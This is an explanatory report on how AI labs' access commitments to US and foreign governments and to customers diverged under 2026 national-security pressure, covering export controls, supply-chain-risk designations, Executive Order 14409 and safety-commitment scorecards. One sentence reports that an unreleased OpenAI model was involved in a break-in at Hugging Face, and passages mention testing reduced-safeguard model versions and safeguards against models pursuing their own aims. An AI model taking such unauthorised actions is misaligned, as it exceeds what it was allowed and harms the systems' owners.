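# How AI labs' access commitments to governments and customers diverge under national-security pressure

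## What access commitments are and how governments press for changes to them

An access commitment is an AI lab's promise that a named party may test or use one of its models on stated terms. The promise can appear in a contract, an agreement with a public agency, a published policy or a press announcement. Labs make these promises to government testers, allied states, armed forces, selected companies and ordinary customers, often about the same model within the same few weeks. In 2026 the US government began to press labs, one at a time and mostly in private, over who may have a new model and when. The resulting promises differ from firm to firm and from country to country.

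### Four kinds of promise

Testing access is a promise to let a public body examine a model, usually before customers can use it. The promise is normally recorded in a memorandum of understanding or a similar document, which states what the two parties intend to do and rarely gives either grounds to sue. Anthropic and OpenAI made such agreements with the US government in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the government has since renegotiated both. The original agreements covered major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they gave the public no view of the testing and left out other leading labs. Testers can receive more access than any customer does. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding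 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, labs frequently give them versions with reduced safeguards or none.

Early access is a promise that selected organisations will get a model before the public does, or instead of the public. A lab usually announces the programme in a public statement and then signs an ordinary service contract with each participant. The contract binds the lab on matters like price, but anyone still waiting for access has only the public statement, which binds the lab to very little. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos 5 model to a small group of partners, it described wider access as a "goal", which no excluded company could enforce in court.

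Continued service is the promise that a model will keep working for a customer who pays for it. This promise is made in a contract, which courts enforce. But a contract cannot oblige a lab to break the law, so a government order takes precedence. Anthropic received such an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and announced the same day that it was cutting off all customers' access to two models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

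Terms of use for a government buyer set out what an agency may do with a model once it has access. They start from the lab's usage policy, its published rules on what users may and may not do, and the two sides write them into a procurement contract, often after negotiation. The signed terms are firm on paper, but the government has powers no other customer has. Anthropic encountered those powers when it kept contractual bans on using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", while the Defense Department wanted any lawful use.

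The legal strength of an access commitment has been a poor predictor of whether it survived. Paying customers had the strongest contracts, yet they lost access to two models in one evening. The US testing agreements were probably unenforceable, but they continued because the US government wanted them to. Britain's testers also relied on voluntary cooperation, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give them its Mythos 5.1 model, apparently at the White House's request. For anyone relying on such a commitment, it is more useful to ask which government could want it changed, and what that government could do to the lab, than how binding it is.

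### The labs and the agencies

Six American companies come up repeatedly. Anthropic makes Claude, including the restricted Mythos models and the Fable models, which have extra safeguards so that the general public can use them. OpenAI makes the GPT models. Google builds its Gemini models at Google DeepMind. Microsoft develops its own models and also sells access to Anthropic's through its cloud service. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. Meta makes the Muse models. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was urging Meta to join a voluntary review that OpenAI, Google and others had accepted.

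Two parts of the US Commerce Department deal with AI labs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models and serves as the labs' main point of contact. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. Both answer to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, so the same department that asks labs to cooperate also took two models off the market in June.

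The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, conveys many of the requests to labs. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up voluntary government review. The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, buys from the labs.

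These offices do not always agree, so a lab that settles a matter with one may not have settled it with the rest of the government. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The Treasury does not directly oversee testing, yet Amazon contacted Bessent when it had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models.

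Abroad, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023 for their capabilities and risk of misuse. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority under the AI Act to supervise general-purpose models, whereas the British and American testers mostly depend on the labs' agreement.

### The means of pressure

The most direct tool is an export-control letter. BIS can confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The company's competitors need not receive one, and the public may learn of it only if the company discloses it or somebody leaks it.

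The letter's reach depends on a legal concept called the deemed export. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled file in San Francisco, for example, the law treats that as an export to Canada. A licence requirement can therefore stop a lab from showing a model to its own foreign staff.

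The main unsettled question is whether this applies to people who only use a model over the internet. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A user sends a prompt and gets an answer back, but never sees the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce would most likely reply, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which a rival puts enormous numbers of questions to a model and trains its own system on the answers. But the same rules exclude a program's compiled code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source from it. The objectors seem to have the better case under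 the existing rules, but a lab has to comply while the dispute continues.

A supply-chain-risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it lets the government keep that supplier out of its systems. Two statutes provide for it:

- Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 the defense secretary can exclude a company from contracts for the military's most sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, as Just Security describes. The secretary must first find in writing that the step is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).
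- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 can potentially reach all federal contracts, in the reading of Lawfare. The act has a route through an interagency council, with 30 days for the company to respond and review by the federal appeals court in Washington, as set out in Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?*.

The Defense Department invoked both statutes against Anthropic in March 2026. Nobody had used the supply chain risk label against an American company before, according to Quartz (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the Pentagon can not only stop buying from the supplier but also bar its products from work that contractors do for the Pentagon. This gives firms that sell to the military their own reason to drop the lab.

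A lab can lose government contracts without a formal finding, because an agency can stop using its product and a president can tell all agencies to stop. Donald Trump gave that order on February 27 in a social media post that cited no legal authority, according to Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. Mayer Brown (2026) reported in March that several agencies, some of them civilian, began dropping Anthropic immediately. The government also loses access to a lab's products when it drops the lab. By early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain-risk designation and adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

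Governments also make informal requests, which can come from any senior official and leave the least trace. In September, ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before AISI received them (the US-first request). In June, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government who the participants were, but said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

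Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* nonetheless calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". It argues that OpenAI agreed because it had watched Commerce shut down Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. The timing fits but cannot by itself show why OpenAI agreed. Better evidence comes from sources at the top AI companies, who told Axios in May, before any export-control letter, that the labs saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". They also said the labs wanted to get defensive tools to security teams faster. Both motives are probably real, and an outsider cannot easily separate them.

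A request also leaves anyone relying on a commitment with no order to challenge in court. Governments can make and withdraw requests quietly. About two weeks after the US-first request became public, a British newspaper reported that the administration had dropped it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### Why pressure rose in April 2026

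The dispute over military terms of use was under way by February, but it involved one lab and one buyer. Wider pressure came after Anthropic decided at the start of April to withhold its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was too good at hacking.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, not a specialised hacking tool, but it was unusually good at programming, and a system that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the model had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A defender could use this skill to repair a hospital's network, but an attacker could use it to shut the network down. Anthropic therefore offered the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations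 that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their systems first.

Anthropic had concluded that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general sale, and had then decided by itself who could have it. This was awkward for an administration that had come to office promising to leave AI alone. Officials could not treat Anthropic as a special case for long, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos by early May, according to Axios. By then, White House staff were considering a formal government role in vetting new models, and some wanted the government to have first access without any power to block a release.

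The restricted release also gave governments and labs a new subject to bargain over, the approved-partner list of organisations allowed to use a model. A government can ask to see the names, add some or hold others back, whereas general release involved no such list. Executive Order 14409 took up the idea within two months, and provides for labs and the government to choose "trusted partners" together.

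### Timeline, February to December 2026

- **February 24:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).
- **February 26:** Anthropic refuses.
- **February 27:** Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth calls for a supply-chain-risk designation.
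- **March 4:** Anthropic receives the Defense Department's formal letters.
- **March 9:** Anthropic files two lawsuits against the designation.
- **Early April:** Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.
- **May 5:** CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **May 21:** A planned signing of the AI executive order falls through because Trump dislikes the draft, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.
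- **June 2:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **June 12:** Commerce sends Anthropic an export-control letter covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both for everyone.
- **June 26:** Commerce exempts certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.
- **June 26:** OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.
- **July 1:** Anthropic's two withdrawn models return.
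- **July 8:** News breaks that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- **August:** The White House finalises the federal framework for voluntary review and keeps it unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- **Late August:** A California judge finds one of the two designations "unlawful retaliation", as reported by Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
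- **September 24:** Politico reports the US-first request.
- **September 25:** The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one.
- **October 9:** Trump's AI task force tells developers that they must report security incidents involving their models.
- **October 11:** The Telegraph reports that the administration has reversed the US-first request.
- **November:** Anthropic introduces Mythos 5.2.
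- **December:** Security teams and life scientists still need Anthropic's vetting to use Mythos 5.2, under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

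## How to judge whether two commitments are consistent

Two access commitments can differ without conflicting. A lab can promise government testers a model without its safeguards, promise customers the same model with them, and keep both promises. Even promises with nearly identical wording can conflict if each guarantees its recipient first access. A reader can check whether two promises are consistent by breaking each into its parts, comparing the parts side by side, and looking for four faults.

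### The parts of a commitment

Public statements often leave out some of these parts. These gaps matter because the lab can later fill them as it likes.

| Part | What to find out | How similar promises can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Which organisation, and which people inside it | "The government" may mean one testing unit or every agency that asks |
| Model version | Which model, at which stage | An early copy, the final candidate, or a later update under the same name |
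| Moment | Before, at or after release | "Before release" can mean a month or an afternoon |
| Depth of access | What the recipient can see and do | The ordinary interface, a version without safeguards, internal documents, or the weights |
| Duration | How long access lasts | One round of tests, or a standing right that covers the next model too |
| Exceptions | What releases the lab from the promise | A legal order, or a phrase like "where possible" |
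| Notice | How much warning the lab gives before changing the terms | Thirty days in writing, or a new web page |
| Remedy | What the recipient can do if the lab fails | Claim a refund, complain to a regulator, or nothing |

Two commitments that look the same can cover different models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies that signed in July 2023 and the eight more that signed in September appeared to have made the same eight commitments. But the July text covered models more powerful than any the industry had released, while the September text covered models more powerful than each company's own best. A company trailing the leaders could therefore launch its strongest model yet without the July text applying, though the September text would cover the launch.

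A more recent dispute concerned Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangers it tests for and how it will respond, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when a watchdog group asked for these evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model, which is plausible but unproven. A promise to test "the model" needs a version name and a rule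 for when an update counts as a new model.

OpenAI and Google can both truthfully say that outsiders tested their models before release, but the claim means something different for each. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 (saved copies of the unfinished model) as well as the final launch candidates, according to its survey response in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety evaluations, though it documented the changes, so its customers received a model slightly different from the one evaluated.

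What a test can find depends on how much access the tester has. If a model refuses to write an attack program, a tester using the ordinary interface learns that the safeguard works, but not what the model could do for somebody who got past it. For that reason, OpenAI's cyber evaluations of GPT-5.5 included a version that refused less often. A government with the ordinary interface and one with the reduced-refusal version both have "testing access", but they may well reach different conclusions about the same model.

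Exceptions do the most damage when a company announces them only after it needs them. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to coding models. OpenAI faced a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber capability. That rating seemed to require extra safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators who read the text found no ambiguity, and no independent body could settle the matter before the launch. Both cases involved safety promises,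 but access promises have the same drafting problem.

Two documents from the same lab can also carry different penalties for breaking them. Anthropic has a detailed safety policy that no law obliges it to follow, and it published a second, less detailed framework to satisfy a California statute, SB 53. The company can comply with both, so they do not contradict each other. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If Gallagher has described the two documents correctly, the fine applies to the vaguer one, so the detailed policy is the wrong document to quote as evidence of what Anthropic must do.

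### Four faults to look for

Once the parts are side by side, check whether:

1. the lab cannot keep both promises
2. the lab treats similar recipients differently and gives no reason
3. the lab has changed the terms without telling the people who rely on them
4. the lab's conduct differs from its public words

Contradictions in timing are easy to miss, because each promise looks reasonable by itself.

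Suppose a lab hands over a new model 30 days before launch (an invented figure). It has promised US agencies *r* days with the model before anyone else may see it, and a second government *t* days of testing before launch. The second government cannot start until the US agencies finish, so the lab can keep both promises only if *r* + *t* ≤ 30.

- With *r* = 20 and *t* = 10, the total is 30. Both promises hold, with no days to spare.
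- With *r* = 20 and *t* = 14, the total is 34. The lab has to launch four days late or hand the model over four days earlier. Otherwise it will break its word to one of the governments.

The conflict comes from the exclusive period and not from the amount of testing. If both governments could test at once, the lab would need only the longer of the two periods, and 20 days fits easily into 30. A government in the second position therefore gains more from getting the exclusivity removed than from shortening its own tests. (The US-first request of September 2026 asked for a head start of this kind.)

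Even the case that works could easily fail. If the second government meant ten working days, those would take at least twelve calendar days and raise the total to 32. Or if the lab finds a flaw on day 15 and sends the US agencies a corrected version, the agencies may reasonably want their 20 days again, which would run past the launch date before the second government had seen anything.

Labs often keep such agreements private, so the two governments may not know each other's terms. In that case, only the lab can check whether it can keep both commitments. Anyone accepting a promise of early access should ask whether another party has an exclusive right to the model in the same period, and how long that right lasts.

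### When unequal treatment is justified

A lab's access commitments need not give every recipient identical terms. The 2023 White House commitments applied nearly the same text to every signatory, so companies that mostly do not develop models promised to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend fitting commitments to each company's role, and the same reasoning supports fitting access terms to each recipient's role.

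Weaker security at the recipient is probably the best reason for giving it less access, but the reason has to fit the difference in treatment. If intruders could easily get into an agency's network, a lab that sends it the weights risks the theft of the whole model, which justifies withholding them. Poor security is a much weaker argument against letting the same agency test the model on the lab's own servers, because the weights stay there. It also does not explain why the agency should wait three weeks longer than another one.

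Other differences can also justify unequal terms. The law may require a licence for one recipient and not another. A team that repairs hospital software has a more urgent need for a model that finds security flaws than a marketing firm does. A government unit with no specialists in biological weapons would gain little from a model with its biological safeguards removed.

A lab can test any of these reasons by applying it to everyone else on the list. If it turns down one agency over security but gives the same access to a company whose security is no better, security was not the real reason. Outsiders will often lack the facts to check this. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure of how a firm protects its weights could weaken that protection, and recipients have the same worry about their own networks. A lab can meet the standard by giving its reason privately to the party it turned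 down.

A request from another government is a harder case. If a lab cuts off access because Washington asked it to, the lab should say so. That explanation doesn't identify any shortcoming the excluded party could fix. But the excluded party does learn that its access depends on a third party's consent, and it should value the lab's promise accordingly.

### Changed terms

A lab may have good reasons for changing a commitment, but it is at fault if it does so quietly. Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the research group SaferAI, examined the published safety frameworks of twelve companies and found that some commitments had weakened from one version to the next. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a change log and a stated reason. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the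 company released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds on cyber tests, and its final framework of August 2025 no longer included the thresholds. xAI may have removed them for a reason unrelated to Grok 4's results, but readers have no way of knowing.

Anthropic made a larger change more openly. In February 2026 it published a new version of its safety policy that dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Whether or not the decision was right, Anthropic disclosed it, so anyone who had relied on the promise could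 see that it was gone.

### How companies scored on their 2023 White House commitments

Comparing words with conduct takes more work because it requires collecting evidence of the conduct. Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to do this for AI companies' promises to a government. Fifteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws.

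The researchers used the commitments' own words to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 on each of the 16 companies. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. That is a fair amount of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to vague wording in the commitments.

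The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the promises already suited the earlier signatories' business practices. If so, the scores are not evidence that signing changed what any company did.

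Protection of model weights was the weakest commitment by either of the paper's averages, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The averages seem to differ because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while the score table gives it full marks. Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws was also weak, at 34.4%.

One indicator, whether a company shared non-public information with the government, bears directly on access. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, for their 2024 agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. All 16 companies had joined a consortium run by the same institute, but the researchers found no evidence that members shared non-public information through it and gave no credit for membership alone.

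A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public document. The companies had promised to publish their actions under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have kept the others without publishing what they did. High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

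The researchers also used only what the companies had published about themselves, excluding journalism and leaks. This seriously limits what the evidence can show about access commitments, which are often made in confidential agreements. A lab that honoured a secret testing agreement and a lab that broke one would look the same in this evidence, which is also nearly two years old.

### Later scorecards

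The next large set of promises was easier to check, because a company either publishes a document by a deadline or doesn't. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group behind Gallagher's cases, found that most of the sixteen had not met every part of the promise. The number of signatories later rose to twenty, and eight of those had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

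Stelling and colleagues assessed what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 criteria that draw on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have reached 54%. The standard was deliberately high, so the low scores matter less than the reasons for them. The researchers marked down phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which most companies used for important steps like pausing development. In the table above, these phrases would count as exceptions with no limits.

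These scores are based only on companies' documents, so they don't measure whether companies do what they committed to. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, also grades companies' conduct. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter edition of its assessment, which covered eight companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near a danger threshold. The institute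 also judged that reassuring statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying.

The grades warrant caution. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and several reviewers hold strong views on AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their weights. The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies report. The weakened pledges are firmer evidence than the letter grades, since anyone can compare the old and new texts. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, nine days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, so the grades do not cover most of that year's disputes over access.

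A company's rank also depends on what the graders measured. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's document made more explicit commitments, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Both results can be right, so someone deciding whether to rely on a lab's promise needs to know whether a score reflects how promises are worded or whether the lab keeps them.

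None of these scorecards compares what a lab promised one government with what it promised another, so anyone relying on such a promise has to make the comparison themselves. They will get little help from auditors, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks as limited, with no standard external audit.

A precise promise makes up for some of this. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that required its nonprofit foundation to add, within a year, one director who was not on the for-profit company's board. Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. On *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site harshly critical of the company, opponents complained that OpenAI had done the bare minimum but agreed that it had met the requirement.

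## Agreements to let the US government test models before release

The US government examines unreleased models under two overlapping arrangements. CAISI has an agreement with each of five labs, and since August 2026 the White House has had a voluntary framework that involves a different set of agencies. Neither arrangement's text is public, so outsiders know about them only from official announcements, an executive order, accounts by people briefed on a White House meeting, and a list of documents that the government refused to release in a lawsuit.

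### The CAISI agreements

In their August 2024 agreements with the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to "major new models", a phrase quoted by the Congressional Research Service. That wording does not define "major" or specify how long before release a lab must provide access.

The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover evaluation before release, assessment after deployment, and targeted research on capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Assessment after deployment matters because labs update models after launch and users keep finding new ways around safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation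 ahead of guardrails.

CAISI said it renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Outsiders don't know which clauses changed, so they can't tell whether the government gained access or gave some up. Details of the agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, leaving outsiders even less to compare.

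No published term requires a lab to wait for CAISI's results, lets CAISI delay a launch, or specifies what happens if the testers find something dangerous. Without such terms, the CAISI agreements are, on the public evidence, research partnerships rather than reviews.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The June order set up something closer to a review. Its text in the Federal Register describes a process with four steps:

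1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, develop a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. They also set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development reaches that threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
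3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will get early access.

In the third step, the government gets the model up to 30 days before the trusted partners do, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. Many accounts, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), describe this step as a month of vetting before public release. If a lab gives the government a model on March 1, allows the full 30 days, and then gives its partners two weeks, the partners start on March 31 and the public gets the model on April 14, two weeks later than a customer counting 30 days from the handover would expect.

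Thirty days is also a maximum, so a lab that offers the government three days, or none, still complies with the order.

CAISI has no named role in deciding which models are covered. The agencies had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent body in the Commerce Department, when they designed the process, but no Commerce official is on the list of those the NSA director consults about each model. A lab that has worked with CAISI since 2024 therefore cannot assume that its contacts there know whether its next model is covered.

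The benchmark is also narrower than CAISI's work because it measures only cyber capabilities. Read literally, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only mediocre hacking abilities.

The White House's case rests mostly on section 3(c) of the order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. This stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for requiring a licence. They can still use other laws, because section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a lab that thought the process had become compulsory would have to sue under some other law.

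### The 90-day draft and the cancelled signing

Trump called off the May 21 signing of an earlier draft hours before it was due, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). That draft had a 90-day review window. Industry representatives argued that such a long window would slow product releases, and the signed order's window is 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

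Accounts conflict on whether the 90 days were ever compulsory. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, describes the draft as a request for voluntary submissions, while The Next Web describes a mandatory review with formal powers of evaluation for the government. An editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, the day after the cancelled ceremony. The voluntary version is therefore more likely, because removing a mandatory regime would have meant rewriting most of section 3, whereas changing 90 days to 30 would have been a small edit. This assumes that Politico had the draft Trump rejected and not a hasty revision of it.

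If so, companies won a shorter window from the White House but not the voluntary principle, which they already had.

### The framework shown to companies on August 4

The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. On August 3 a White House official said it "was complete by the deadline", as quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the firms at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. It is less clear what they agreed to do, because the framework is voluntary and nobody has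 published a signed commitment.

People briefed on the meetings gave Axios the fullest account of the framework's contents (*Scoop*, 2026). They said that a covered frontier model is closed-source (its developer keeps the weights private and sells access), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The benchmark may make these terms more precise, but it is classified. The framework's definition also differs from the order, which mentions neither closed source nor risks beyond hacking.

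Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This lets testers examine roughly what customers will get, but a lab that learns of a serious flaw three weeks before launch has little time to fix it.

The restriction on the lab's own staff may be the most burdensome term. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have only limited access. Labs use their newest models to write code and run research, so a lab that submitted one could lose much of that use for up to a month. The rule has a reasonable purpose. As Nolan points out, critics of earlier proposals had complained that nobody oversees how a lab uses a model internally before release, and an unreleased OpenAI model had just been involved in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. But a lab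 deciding whether to volunteer would want to know how much access its employees would keep.

Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge, and CAISI's role is unclear. After the order, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviews while agencies implement the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much of the work should be public. The 2024 agreements did not require CAISI to publish anything, so officials could pause the reports without breaching them.

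### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Axios' sources said it explicitly disclaims any restriction on these models after their release.

Leaving open-weight models out of the review is backwards on safety grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so testing could still prevent harm only if it happens before release. In an August article that the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) later filed in court, Mark MacCarthy argued that the review should apply to open-weight models.

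Competition is a better argument for the exemption. The open models that worry Washington most come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review, so a month's delay would affect only their American rivals. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, had people at the August 4 meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. No source shows that Huang asked for the exemption.

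Not all American developers of open models welcomed the exemption. Some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models as "government-approved", and that they could not tell whether the government would accept an open model if they offered one. The exemption may also be temporary, so a company planning an open release for 2027 can't count on it. Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

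### The refusal to publish

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies. The order did not require publication. Mitchell's sources reported two justifications for the secrecy: national security, and that the document was still changing. Yet officials also told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework later in August, Semafor reported.

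Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The Center for American Progress reports that several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. In September more than two dozen organisations from left and right signed a letter asking for the framework to be published, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

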